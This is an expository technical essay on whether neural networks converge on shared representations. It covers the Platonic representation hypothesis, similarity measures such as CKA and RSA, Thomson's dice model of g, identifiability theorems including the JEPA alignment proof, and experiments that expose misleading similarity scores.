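The pairwise similarity is 0.5 for three networks, 0.89 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. No block is common to all of them, because each is missing from one network.

A score of 0.89 does reflect near-complete agreement in one sense. Although no block is common to all ten networks, each network is close to a larger one that has all ten blocks. Each shares nine blocks with the larger network, so their CKA is 9/√(9 × 10) = 0.95.

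"Common target" can therefore mean either the intersection, which contains only what every network represents, or the union, which contains everything that at least one network represents. For these ten networks, the intersection is empty, but all ten approximate the union well.

The claim that networks share a universal component is about the intersection of what they represent. The Platonic hypothesis is closer to a claim about the union, since Huh and colleagues expect networks to capture more of the world as they improve. If every network eventually filled all its gaps, the intersection would grow to equal the union, and the networks would reach a common limit. The ten networks are therefore not a counterexample to the Platonic hypothesis. They do show that networks with no universal component can still have very high pair scores, and that the missing 0.11 need not be noise, because here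 it comes entirely from a specific omission in each network.

The existence of a union is no evidence for the Platonic hypothesis either, because any collection of networks has one. Ten networks that each have one block, all different, score 0 with each other and 1/√(1 × 10) = 0.32 with their union. Evidence for the hypothesis would have to show that networks get closer to the union as they improve. Bosch and colleagues predict that a huge model combining all *Umwelten* would need some way to select the information relevant to a particular system, and that only subspaces of the model would describe any individual system well. They also doubt that a bee with more brain capacity and more data would end up with human representations. A bee's representations could therefore form one subspace of the union without ever approaching the whole.

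### Why an average representation always exists

Another way to obtain a candidate target is to average the networks' representations. *Multi-way Representation Alignment* (Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues, 2026) does this with generalized Procrustes analysis, which rotates every network's vectors to fit a provisional average, recomputes the average, and repeats. This method produces an average for any set of networks, even if they have nothing in common.

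Achara and colleagues also prove that agreement with an average follows from agreement between pairs. For *M* vectors of length 1, the mean cosine between the vectors and the direction of their average is

*c* = (1/*M*) √(*M* + 2*S*)

where *S* is the sum of the cosines over all pairs. They apply this to different networks' vectors for one input, but it holds for any vectors of length 1, including kernels scaled to that length. With three pair scores of 0.5, *S* is 1.5 and *c* is 0.82, whether the three networks share one block or each pair shares a different one. Comparing networks with their average kernel therefore tells us nothing new about which arrangement we have. For three networks that share nothing at all, *c* is still 0.58, because each of them contributed a third of the average. Achara and colleagues found that the average becomes an unreliable guide when the representations are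 too weakly related.

The formula does give an upper limit on how closely one kernel can match the networks on average, because no kernel has a higher mean cosine with them than their own average. If every pair in a large population scores 0.5, *c* is close to √0.5, so no kernel can have a mean cosine much above 0.71 with the networks. We can therefore use pair scores to determine how closely the networks could approximate one kernel, but not whether they all share any part of it.

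If networks converge on a target, the differences between pairs must shrink toward zero, because two networks within 5 degrees of the target are within 10 degrees of each other. Conversely, if, for any tolerance we choose, all pairs of networks above some level of capability fall within it, the networks approach a single kernel on those inputs. Successive generations of a model can resemble each other more and more closely without converging. Steps of 1 degree, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on keep shrinking, but their sum grows without limit, so the models can keep drifting.

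Rising similarity scores are also not enough to establish a common target. If ten networks each have one gap that no amount of training fills, their similarity could rise for years and then stop at 0.89.

### Comparing three or more networks at once

A defender of the common target can reply that these arrangements are contrived. They can also point out, correctly, that a researcher with access to the networks could tell the arrangements apart. The arrangements look the same only because we reduced each pair of networks to a single number.

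Generalized canonical correlation analysis, which extends CCA to three or more networks, can separate them. One version works as follows:

1. Take a pattern over the inputs, such as how red each object is.
2. For each network, fit the linear readout that best reproduces the pattern, and record the fraction of the pattern's variance that it explains.
3. Add up these fractions over the networks. Find the pattern with the highest total, then the best pattern uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

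A pattern's total equals the number of networks only if the pattern can be read out perfectly from all of them. If each block is a single feature, the totals are 3, 1, 1 and 1 when all three networks share shape, and 2, 2 and 2 when each pair shares a different property. The squares of the totals add up to 12 in both cases, which is why the pair scores can't distinguish them. The cubes, which also depend on what three networks have in common, add up to 30 in the first case and 24 in the second.

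Results from real networks are harder to interpret. A total of 2 might come from a pattern that two networks represent fully and the third not at all, or from one that each network represents two-thirds of. Researchers have to look at the separate fractions to tell which. For the ten networks with one gap each, every total is 9, which could be hard to distinguish from a noisy 10. As with ordinary CCA, every pattern looks universal when the layers have as many neurons as there are inputs, so researchers have to test the readouts on inputs not used to fit them.

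Another test is to translate a representation from one network to the next and back to the start. Achara and colleagues note that when researchers fit a separate map for each pair, going from A to C through B may give a different result from going directly. This can happen when each pair shares a different property. The best rotation from A to B matches shape with shape, which leaves A's texture to map to B's colour. From B to C, colour maps to colour and shape to texture. From C back to A, texture maps to texture and colour to shape. A's shape and texture have then swapped, whereas shape comes back as shape when all three networks share it.

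Mapping every network into one shared space removes such conflicts, but the networks may still have no component in common. For example, three networks could each encode a different two of shape, colour and texture. A three-dimensional shared space would hold all three features, although no feature is in every network. Achara and colleagues tested ten text models, one per language, on translated TED talks. Given a sentence in one language, they looked for its translation among the vectors of another model. The top match was correct 43.0% of the time with separate maps for each pair of models and 43.3% with one shared space. Requiring the maps to be consistent therefore did not reduce accuracy, but this result doesn't show whether all ten models share any feature. To find that out, researchers have to decompose the representations and look for the same component in each.

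### Spearman's general factor and Thomson's dice

Psychologists had much the same argument about intelligence more than a century ago. In 1904 Charles Spearman claimed that all intellectual activities "have in common one fundamental function (or groups of functions)", in the words that *Bifactor Models for Predicting Criteria by General and Specific Factors* quotes. This general factor came to be called *g*. His evidence was a pattern in the correlations between pairs of mental tests. In a table of these correlations, any two columns were roughly proportional. This means that for any four tests

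*r*₁₃*r*₂₄ − *r*₁₄*r*₂₃ ≈ 0

where *r*₁₃ is the correlation between tests 1 and 3. A single general factor, plus abilities specific to each test, produces this pattern. Spearman argued that "group factors", which affect some tests but not others, would not.

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, answered with ten imaginary tests made from dice. Each test's score was the total of a set of dice, and two tests correlated because they shared some of their dice. The correlation is the number of shared dice divided by the square root of the product of the two sets' sizes, which is also the formula for CKA between networks made of blocks. For example, tests with 20 and 21 dice that share five correlate at 5/√(20 × 21) = 0.244. Of Thomson's 145 dice, 109 counted toward only one test, and none counted toward more than five tests.

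The resulting correlations differed by only 0.016 on average from those of tests with a real general factor. Thomson estimated that it would take more than a thousand subjects to tell the two apart. He and his students then threw 5,220 dice to simulate a class of 36 boys, and the results passed Spearman's test for a general factor. Spearman had assumed that group factors do not overlap, and Thomson showed that overlapping ones can produce the same pattern as a general factor. The ten networks with one gap each produce this pattern exactly, because all their pair scores are equal and the difference above is therefore always zero.

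Spearman protested that Thomson had arranged the dice to get this result. Thomson agreed that the arrangement wasn't random, but replied that many other arrangements would also pass the test, so passing it could not show that a general factor exists. He called the existence of general ability "an entirely open question" as far as the mathematics went.

Thomson later proposed a model that needs no special arrangement. In his "sampling theory", each test draws at random on a large pool of small causes, which he called bonds. For networks, this might mean a pool of 1,000 blocks from which each of ten networks learns a random half. Two networks then share about 250 of their 500 blocks and score about 0.5. The chance that all ten learn a particular block is 1 in 1,024, so we should expect all ten to share only about one block. Every pair would also score 0.5 if all ten networks shared the same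 250 blocks and each had 250 more that no other network learned. A joint comparison of all ten would easily distinguish the two cases, because the shared blocks would appear in all ten networks, whereas most blocks learned at random would appear in about five.

In *A Gaggle of g's*, Tredoux (2025) defends Spearman by arguing that a bond which can contribute to any test is already a piece of general ability, so Thomson's model assumes *g* in small pieces instead of explaining it away. The algebra partly supports him. A network with half the pool scores 0.71 with the whole pool, and two such networks score 0.5 with each other, which is 0.71 × 0.71, just as if the pool were a general factor. The whole pool can therefore serve as *g*, although Thomson was right that no part of it need be shared by every network.

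The sampling model also shows how similarity could rise with capability even if networks learned at random. If each network learns a random fraction *p* of the pool, the similarity between any two is about *p*. Similarity therefore grows as the networks learn more, but it reaches 1 only if each network learns the whole pool. Under the Umwelt hypothesis, a network's constraints would permanently prevent it from learning part of the pool.

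The argument over *g* continues. Tredoux reports that Thomson conceded in his obituary of Spearman that there was "probably" a general factor. In 1950 Thomson also allowed that *g* might be real in the sense of being useful, though perhaps no more real than an average, but he dropped his concessions from the next edition of his book. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) revived the sampling theory in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* says that intelligence researchers largely ignore the theory but can't easily dismiss it, partly because it seems impossible to devise a test that measures only one ability. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, the most common view is still that *g* causes performance on the tests. The alternative is that *g* results from that performance,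 as an average does.

Thomson and Spearman had to infer hidden causes from test scores, whereas researchers who study artificial networks can record every neuron.

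## Mathematical results on when training fixes a representation

Researchers choose the objective that an artificial network is trained on and can write it as a formula. They can therefore sometimes prove which representations the network can end up with, if it meets the proof's assumptions. Most of the theorems so far cover networks that learn one task from one body of data, which is a much narrower case than comparing a vision model with a language model.

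### From fewer solutions to one

Huh and colleagues first argue that representations converge because each new task rules out some of them. Cao and Yamins, whom they cite, call this the contravariance principle. But the set of remaining representations can keep shrinking without ever being reduced to one.

The dog, wolf, goldfish and shark from the earlier example can each be represented by three numbers. The first is *a* for mammals and −*a* for fish, the second is *b* for pets and −*b* for wild animals, and the third is *c* for the dog and the shark and −*c* for the other two. A weighted sum of these numbers, plus a constant, can reproduce any labels for the four animals, so no further question about them can rule out any positive values of *a*, *b* and *c*. Even the hardest possible set of tasks fixes this representation only up to an invertible linear map, which leaves CCA unchanged but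 can change CKA and the nearest-neighbour score. A network can also record something that none of the tasks needs, such as the time of day in each photograph.

A larger network may get closer to the best representation, but if many representations are equally good, it can also reach more of them. Huh and colleagues rely on a bias toward simple solutions to offset this. An explicit penalty on large weights, such as weight decay, can create this bias, but they argue that deep networks have it even without such a penalty.

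A preference for simplicity can single out one kernel. Suppose training minimizes the average squared length of the animals' vectors plus the squared weights of the readouts that answer the questions. With one question for each of the three groupings, the solution is *a* = *b* = *c* = 1. If a network instead has sixteen questions that separate the mammals from the fish, such as whether the animal has hair or breathes air, and one question for each of the other two groupings, the solution is *a* = 2 and *b* = *c* = 1. For another network with sixteen questions about pets instead, it is *b* = 2 and *a* = *c* = 1. Each of these two networks has only one solution up to rotation, and each can answer all of the other's questions, but the CKA between them is only 0.5.

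The argument from simplicity therefore yields one solution for each mix of tasks. Huh and colleagues restrict their claim to networks that have to do well at many tasks. Such networks may face similar mixes if developers train them on much the same text and images. Bosch and colleagues would call this an overlap in constraints.

### A kernel of co-occurrence

Huh and colleagues derive their candidate for the endpoint in an idealized world, which consists of a sequence of separate events. Every kind of observation is one-to-one, so each event has exactly one photograph and one caption, and no two events share either. The network is a contrastive learner, which means that it learns to tell pairs that belong together from pairs that do not:

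1. A positive pair consists of two observations that occur within a fixed time of each other. A negative pair consists of two observations drawn independently.
2. The network sees a pair (*x*, *y*) and has to judge which kind it is, using only the inner product of the two vectors.
3. By Bayes's rule, the best possible judgement is the log odds

log [*P*(positive | *x*, *y*) / *P*(negative | *x*, *y*)] = log [*P*(*x*, *y*) / (*P*(*x*) *P*(*y*))] + constant

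where *P*(*x*, *y*) is the probability of drawing *x* and *y* as a positive pair, and the constant depends on how many pairs of each kind the network sees.

4. A network that judges perfectly must therefore have the kernel ⟨*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)⟩ = *K*_PMI(*x*, *y*) + constant.

*K*_PMI is the pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of the ratio between how often two things occur together and how often they would by chance. If dogs and leashes each make up 10% of observations, independent draws would pair them 1% of the time. If 4% of positive pairs combine them, the entry for dog and leash is log 4, or about 1.39. An entry is negative when two things occur together less often than they would by chance.

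The final step extends this result to other modalities. Because observations correspond one-to-one with events, two captions occur together exactly as often as the photographs of the same two events. The image and text networks therefore learn the same kernel, which describes the events themselves.

This requires unlimited data, perfect training and vectors long enough to hold the whole table. Not every table of numbers can be written as inner products, so Huh and colleagues also assume that the world is smooth enough for this one to be. They say that the argument holds strictly only for one-to-one observations. If captions call both the dog and the wolf "an animal", for example, the text network has to use the same vector for both events. Suppose that the two are equally common, and that the dog occurs with a leash four times as often as chance would predict and the wolf a quarter as often.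 The photographs then give log 4 = 1.39 for the dog and log ¼ = −1.39 for the wolf, but the captions give log 2.125 = 0.75 for both.

The derivation covers different modalities, but not different data or tasks. If one network trains on city photographs, where most dogs are on a leash, and another trains on farm photographs, the co-occurrences differ, so the networks learn different kernels. A longer time window also changes the kernel.

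Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colours by computing a representation from how often colours occur near each other in photographs and comparing it with language models' representations of colour words. Both kinds of representation roughly matched the layout of colours in human perception. This is encouraging, but matching colours is much easier than matching whole scenes because colour perception has only three dimensions.

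### Networks that make identical predictions

Statisticians call a model identifiable if enough data would determine its parameters. Neural networks are not identifiable in this sense, because swapping two neurons gives different parameters and the same outputs. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, asked a weaker question, whether the data determine the representation up to a linear map. They considered networks that give output *y* the probability

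*p*(*y* | *x*) = exp(*f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*)) / Σ exp(*f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*′))

where the dot is an inner product and the sum runs over all possible outputs *y*′. Here *f*(*x*) is the representation at the last layer before the output, and *g*(*y*) is a vector that the network learns for each output. In a language model, *x* is the text so far and *y* is the next token, which is a word or part of one. GPT-3 and ordinary image classifiers both have this form.

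Suppose that two such networks assign the same probability to every output for every input. The proof that their representations match has three steps:

1. Divide the probability of one output *y*₁ by that of another, *y*₂. The sum cancels, and the logarithm of the ratio is *f*(*x*)·(*g*(*y*₁) − *g*(*y*₂)). The other network, with *f*′ and *g*′, must give the same number.
2. Do this for *M* pairs of outputs, where *M* is the number of entries in *f*(*x*). Together, the equations say that *L*ᵀ*f*(*x*) = *L*′ᵀ*f*′(*x*), where the columns of *L* and *L*′ are the differences between output vectors.
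3. If *L* and *L*′ are invertible, solve for *f*(*x*). The result is *f*(*x*) = *Af*′(*x*), with the same invertible matrix *A* for every input.

The requirement in the last step, called the diversity condition, can be met only with at least *M* + 1 outputs. Language models easily have enough. GPT-2, for example, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and its representations have far fewer dimensions. A classifier with ten classes has enough only if its last layer has at most nine neurons.

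Roeder and colleagues also report that trained networks come closer to this linear relation with more data, more capacity and longer training. But an invertible linear map can change distances and neighbours, as it did when it turned our rectangle of animals into its stretched copy. Two networks with identical predictions can therefore have quite different kernels. The theorem allows the networks to have different architectures, but requires them to have the same possible outputs and give the same answer to every input. It can therefore apply to repeated training on one task, but not to a vision model and a language model.

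### Networks that make nearly identical predictions

Two trained networks never make exactly the same predictions. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that the guarantee can fail even when the predictions differ only slightly. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure in machine learning. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two networks' probabilities, with each output weighted by its probability under the first network.

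Their construction uses four animals. One network represents each photograph as a vector of length 1, which points north for the dog, east for the wolf, south for the goldfish and west for the shark. Its output vector for each animal points the same way and has length ρ. A second network swaps the directions of the wolf and the goldfish, for both their photographs and their output vectors. Each photograph's vector still points the same way as the output vector for its label, so both networks give the right answer with the same confidence. They differ only in the probabilities they assign to the wrong answers. For a photograph of a dog, the first network gives the wolf a higher probability than the goldfish, and the second does the reverse.

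| Length ρ of the output vectors | Probability of the right answer | KL divergence | Mean squared CCA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.0005 | 0.5 |

The predictions become almost identical as ρ grows, but the representations do not change. No linear map turns one network's representations into the other's. The CCA score is 0.5 because the two networks share only one distinction, which separates the dog and shark from the wolf and goldfish. In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 while the average canonical correlation never rose above 0.001.

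The linear relation breaks down because Roeder and colleagues' proof uses logarithms of probabilities, in which tiny probabilities matter as much as large ones. At ρ = 10, the first network gives a photographed dog a 1 in 22,000 chance of being a wolf, and the second gives it about 1 in 485 million. That difference is large in logarithms but has almost no effect on the KL divergence or the usual training loss. If every training image has one correct label, both networks can come as close as we like to the lowest possible loss.

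This shows that such pairs exist, but not that training produces them. Nielsen and colleagues looked for them by repeatedly training image classifiers whose representations consisted of only two numbers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Some pairs of classes, such as trucks and automobiles, were neighbours every time, but others were not. Trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one network, and between automobiles and horses in another. These two networks had nearly equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18) and an average canonical correlation of 0.55.

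The experiment resembles the construction but does not reproduce it, because the KL divergence between these networks was about 1.1, which is not small. The representations also have only two dimensions, so the ten classes have to line up around a circle, where each has only two neighbours. A representation with hundreds of dimensions could put trucks near automobiles, ships and horses at once.

Nielsen and colleagues restored the guarantee with a stricter distance between predictions. For each output, they take its log-probability under each network and rescale it by how much that network's log-probabilities vary. They measure how much the difference between the two networks' rescaled values varies across inputs, repeat this with inputs and outputs exchanged, and keep the largest value. Two additional terms with small weights make the result a proper distance. If this distance is at most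 ε, then the representations' dissimilarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2*M*ε.

This bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2*M*), which is 0.25 for two-dimensional representations and 0.0005 for thousand-dimensional ones. The two CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart, so the bound is uninformative for them. The condition would also be very hard to meet for language models. Still, when Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks twenty times each on an artificial task, the wider networks' predictions were closer to each other by this measure, and their representations were more similar. This supports the idea that capacity promotes agreement, at least among networks that learn the same task from the same data.

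### Earlier layers and hidden causes

These results concern only the last layer before the output, whereas most comparisons of networks use layers in the middle. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, extended the theory to those layers. They split a network into a part *f*, which leads up to the layer in question, and a part *g*, which leads from there to the output. Suppose that training fixes the output and that *g* nearly preserves distances. The distances at the middle layer must then nearly match those at the output. Two trained networks can differ at that layer only by a rotation, a reflection, a shift and an error of at most

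ε = *c* √(2*L* + *L*²) Δ

where *c* and Δ are constants that do not depend on the network, and 1 + *L* limits how much *g* stretches or shrinks small distances.

This is a stronger conclusion than agreement up to a linear map, because a rotation preserves the kernel, but it also needs a strong assumption. The square root is 0 if *g* preserves distances exactly, but already 0.14 if *g* changes them by 1%, and 1.7 if it can double them. A classifier that gives the same answer for every photograph of a dog has to shrink the distances between those photographs somewhere, so *L* is large at any layer where different dogs still have different representations. The theorem suits autoencoders better, because they have to reconstruct their inputs and can't discard such differences. In small autoencoders for handwritten digits, Nelson and colleagues varied how much the later layers distort distances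 and found that less distortion went with closer agreement between pairs of networks.

Nielsen and colleagues also compared pairs of existing models with the same architecture, training objective and dataset. Two separately trained copies of the language model Pythia-160M differed on average by 15% of the representation's diameter after the best rotation, and by 13% after the best linear map. For two copies of the image classifier ResNet-18, the figures were 21% and 18%. So separately trained copies do have similar representations in practice, even though the researchers' construction shows that they don't have to.

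Nelson and colleagues distinguish statistical from structural identifiability, which people often confuse. A representation is statistically identifiable if every training run gives the same one, and structurally identifiable if every run also recovers the hidden causes that produced the data. A proof of statistical identifiability therefore does not show whether the shared representation is a model of the world.

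Nelson and colleagues prove structural identifiability using assumptions about how the data are generated as well as about the network. The hidden causes must be independent and must not follow a bell curve, and the process that turns them into data must nearly preserve distances. A white square sliding across a black picture meets the last condition, because each small step changes the same number of pixels. An autoencoder that reconstructs such data perfectly, and whose decoder also nearly preserves distances, recovers the causes up to a rotation and a small error. Independent component analysis, a standard statistical method, can then separate them. It is hard to check whether photographs of ordinary scenes come from a process like this.

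### Separate training on images and text

In October 2026, LeCun and Randall Balestriero published the theorem that comes closest to the Platonic hypothesis. They name a 2025 proof by Ziyin and Chuang as the closest earlier one. It showed perfect alignment for deep linear networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method. A linear network has no nonlinear steps, so the whole network computes a single linear map.

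Balestriero and LeCun's theorem covers joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs. A JEPA learns from positive pairs, which are two inputs that count as views of the same thing. Training rewards it for giving the two inputs similar vectors, and a further term prevents it from giving every input the same vector. Networks for any number of modalities, each trained without seeing the others' data, learn the same representation up to one rotation if four conditions hold:

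- The world has finitely many states, and every observation reveals which state produced it.
- All modalities pair the same states with the same probabilities.
- Training finds the best possible solution for the full distribution of data.
- That solution is unique up to rotation.

Because each photograph or caption reveals its state, the proof replaces it with that state in the training problem. The training problems for the image and text networks are then identical, so they have the same solutions. Huh and colleagues' argument about co-occurrence depends on the same substitution.

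Whether the solution is unique depends on the pairs. Suppose our four animals are equally common. When the first view in a pair shows the dog, the second shows the dog 50% of the time, the wolf 30%, the goldfish 15% and the shark 5%. The other animals follow the same pattern. "Mammal or fish" then has a correlation of 0.6 across pairs, "pet or wild" 0.3, and the remaining grouping 0.1. A JEPA with one number per animal learns "mammal or fish", because it has the highest correlation, and one with two numbers also learns "pet or wild". In general, a JEPA with *k* numbers learns the *k* distinctions with the highest correlations, and these are unique up to rotation if the *k*-th correlation is strictly higher than the next.

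Balestriero and LeCun prove this for JEPAs whose representations must consist of uncorrelated numbers with equal variance. This rule partly explains why only a rotation is left undetermined. *Social-JEPA* (2026) notes that without it, a JEPA with no prediction error fixes its representation only up to an invertible linear map. The rule also gives equal prominence to every distinction the network keeps, so the theorem doesn't show whether networks would agree on how prominent each distinction should be without the rule.

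### When the pairs differ

Training on different pairs amounts to training on different tasks. Suppose captions link pets to each other more strongly than they link mammals, so that "pet or wild" has a correlation of 0.6 in text and "mammal or fish" has 0.3. If each network represents an animal with one number, the image network learns "mammal or fish", the text network learns "pet or wild", and their representations have nothing in common. If each uses two numbers, both networks learn both distinctions, and their representations match exactly up to a rotation.

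Balestriero and LeCun prove a limit on how much such differences can matter. After the best rotation, the root-mean-square distance between the two representations is at most

(2√2 / δ) √*k* ‖*K*₁ − *K*₂‖

where *K*₁ and *K*₂ are tables of how often each modality pairs each two states, adjusted for how common the states are, ‖*K*₁ − *K*₂‖ is the most by which their difference can stretch a vector of length 1, and δ is the gap in the second modality. The bound is safe but loose. With one number per animal it comes to 2.83, although even two completely unrelated representations are only 1.41 apart. In 300 randomly generated worlds, the actual distance was never more than 18% of the bound.

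A second result concerns details that only one modality records, such as the wording of a caption or the viewpoint of a photograph. Balestriero and LeCun call these details nuisance. If part of a text network's representation encodes wording, no rotation can match that part to anything in an image network. They prove that the squared error after the best rotation is at least 2*k*(1 − ρ), where ρ is now the fraction of a representation that the scene explains, in whichever network that fraction is smaller.

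A JEPA that pairs two damaged copies of one caption tends to keep the wording, because both copies share it, whereas two captions of a scene by different people share only the scene. Balestriero and LeCun show that next-token prediction has the form of a JEPA that pairs the beginning of a text with its continuation. Both parts share an author and a style, so Balestriero and LeCun expect language models to align with vision less efficiently. They present this as a prediction to test, because their theorem doesn't cover such models.

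### Pairs that always show the same scene

Balestriero and LeCun summarize their condition as requiring each pair to be two observations of one scene. If every observation also reveals the state, as assumed, the dog in the four-animal world would only ever pair with the dog. Every distinction would then agree perfectly across pairs, so all three correlations would be 1, with no gap between them. An image network could learn "mammal or fish" while a text network learned "pet or wild", and neither would have any prediction error.

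*Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (Li, 2026) proves this in general. With 60 states and eight numbers per state, the set of perfect solutions has 436 dimensions, and rotating any one solution covers only 28 of those dimensions. Two perfect solutions can be as far apart as any two representations can be. The paper is a single-author preprint, but its central argument is a few lines long and can be checked with the four animals.

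The theorem is still true. Its formal statement also allows pairs of different but related states, as in the example where the dog sometimes pairs with the wolf. It then requires images and text to relate the same states to the same degree, which nobody has shown for real data. Observations may also reveal only part of the state, as captions do. Li shows that pairs from one scene can then fix a representation again, because a vague caption fits several scenes, which links them. But photographs and captions are vague about different things, so the text network and the image network may learn different representations.

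### What the JEPA experiments found

Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that none of their experiments meets the theorem's conditions exactly, but the experiments do test the broader idea that the choice of pairs affects alignment. In one, they trained text networks of nearly identical design on captions of 29,000 photographs and compared them with DINOv2, a vision model trained on images alone. The network trained on pairs of different captions of the same photograph had a mutual nearest-neighbour score of 0.232, where chance is 0.01. The network trained on pairs of damaged copies of one caption scored 0.132, and one trained on next-token prediction scored 0.122. Giving the next-token network two captions of the same photograph at once raised its score only to 0.132, so access to both captions doesn't explain the advantage.

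The scene explained 80% of the representation in the network that paired different captions, 66% in the one that paired damaged copies and 61% in next-token prediction. The squared error against DINOv2 after the best rotation rose in the same order, from 33.5 to 39.4 to 40.3. The maximum error for 32 numbers is 64, so even the best network was far from matching DINOv2 up to a rotation.

The advantage persisted at a larger scale. On the Wikipedia test that Huh and colleagues used, a 109-million-parameter text network trained on the texts of 940 million web images scored 0.184 with DINOv2. The same network trained by next-token prediction on the same texts scored 0.111, and Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times larger, scored 0.154. But most of these texts came from an automatic captioner whose vision component had learned from images paired with text. In a smaller comparison, replacing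 the captioner's texts with paraphrases of the web pages' own descriptions lowered the score from 0.107 to 0.060. Balestriero and LeCun also tuned the training settings only for their favoured method.

They found some evidence for a rotation specifically. They trained a decoder to write captions from text representations, then gave it image representations converted by a map fitted on one collection of photographs. On new photographs from that collection, an unrestricted linear map did slightly better than a rotation (0.531 against 0.504 on a score of agreement with human captions). On a different collection, it did much worse (0.635 against 0.802). We would expect this if the two representations differ by a rotation, although a rotation also has fewer adjustable numbers and so is less likely to overfit.

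A test on video clips bears most directly on whether there is a single target. Balestriero and LeCun trained one image network on pairs of frames from the same clip and another on pairs of crops from a single frame. The network trained on frames agreed better with a text network that had learned from different captions of the same clip (0.067 against 0.059). The network trained on crops agreed better with DINOv2, which had also learned from crops (0.144 against 0.132). Both differences are small but appeared in every training run. If agreement measured only how close a network is to one common target, we would expect the same image network to score higher in both comparisons.

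## Controlled experiments in which the computation is known

Researchers don't know in advance how similar the representations of two ordinary trained networks should be, so they can't tell whether a similarity score is right. They can test the score by choosing what each network computes, or what its training data share with another network's data. A false positive is a high score for networks that compute different things, and it would suggest a common target where there is none. A false negative is a low score for networks that compute the same thing, and it would lead researchers to miss a real common target.

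### Classifying photographs by a single pixel

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced a false positive in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. They trained VGG-16, a standard image classifier, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and measured the distances between the classes in its representation. They then chose ten positions in the image with a similar pattern of distances. For example, if the network put cats close to dogs and far from trucks, the cat position was close to the dog position and far from the truck position. They marked every photograph with a single pixel at the position for its class and trained a second VGG-16 on the marked photographs.

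The second network learned to rely on the pixel. It classified marked photographs perfectly but did no better than chance on unmarked ones, whereas the first network did equally well on both. Yet on marked photographs, the RSA score between the two networks was about as high as between two normally trained networks. RSA scores were much lower for networks that learned from pixels whose positions did not follow the first network's distances.

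Dujmović and colleagues got a similar result with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques. A network that relied entirely on a small patch added to each image matched the monkeys' neurons as well as a network that had learned from ordinary photographs.

These scores correctly showed that the tables of distances were alike, but that does not imply that the two systems respond to the same features. People do make this inference. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, a later workshop paper on the same problem, notes that networks with high RSA scores are often described as good models of biological vision, although they fail to account for most vision experiments in psychology.

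Ordinary photographs don't have marks in carefully chosen positions, but Dujmović and colleagues argue that the hierarchy of natural categories can have the same effect. Dogs and cats are likely to be closer to each other in shape, colour and texture than either is to an airplane. A network that used only shape and one that used only colour could therefore both separate animals from vehicles, and get a high similarity score. The same could happen between a vision model and a language model if their agreement came mostly from such broad groupings.

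A different set of inputs can expose the error. When Dujmović and colleagues removed the pixels from the test photographs, the scores fell. They also compared two functions, one based on the distance between inputs and one based on the angle between them. The two functions produced nearly the same kernel for a set of birds and bicycles, where large distances went with large angles, but quite different kernels for a set of dogs and airplanes, where they did not. With real networks, though, researchers first have to suspect which features are confounded in the test set.

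### Networks that learn the same hard task

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found false negatives. They trained small networks to answer questions about lists of 32 numbers, each 0 or 1. An easy question is whether one particular number is 1. A hard question is whether exactly one or three of four particular numbers are 1, so changing any of the four reverses the answer. A network trained on one question of each kind learned to answer both perfectly, even for new lists.

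The network nevertheless represented the two answers very unequally. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy answer explained more than 50% of the variance in the last layer before the output, while the hard answer explained only about 5%. The network still used the weaker signal. When the researchers shifted its representations along the direction for the hard answer, its hard answers changed, but its easy answers did not unless the shift was extremely large.

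Most similarity measures give more weight to features with more variance. If we consider only the easy and hard features, the network's kernel has a strength of 10 for the easy one and 1 for the hard one. Its CKA with a network that represents only the easy feature is therefore 0.995, while its CKA with a network that represents only the hard feature is 0.10. Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern with RSA: networks trained on both questions looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one. This is partly a false positive, because the networks trained only on the easy question can't answer the hard one.

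The false negatives appeared in comparisons between networks trained only on hard questions. In some cases, two networks that had learned the same hard questions looked less similar to each other than to a network that had learned only easy ones. Measuring the angle between representations instead of the distance gave much the same results.

Lampinen and colleagues identify two causes, one of which is the order of learning. Networks learn easy features first, and the features they learn first tend to take up more variance. Training a network on the hard question first narrowed the gap in variance between the features but did not close it.

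The other cause is that there are more ways to compute a hard feature. Consider the question of whether exactly one of two numbers is 1. One network could compute "at least one" and "both", and subtract the second from the first. Another could compute "only the first" and "only the second", and add them up. Here are their representations:

| Input | "At least one", "both" | "Only the first", "only the second" | Answer of both networks |
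|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | no |
| 0, 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | yes |
| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | yes |
| 1, 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | no |

The first network gives the two middle inputs the same vector and puts the other two furthest apart. The second gives those other two the same vector and puts the middle two furthest apart. The networks always give the same answer, but their RSA score is −1, the lowest possible, and their CKA is 0.2. No map can turn one representation into the other, because each has lost a distinction the other keeps. In networks that had learned the hard feature first, the gap between the easy and hard features vanished when Lampinen and colleagues allowed for every possible way of encoding the hard feature.

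A different measure would not necessarily help. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a measure that ignores how much variance each feature has gives noise as much weight as signal. For example, in a network with two yes-or-no outputs, only two dimensions of the last layer can affect the answers, however many neurons it has.

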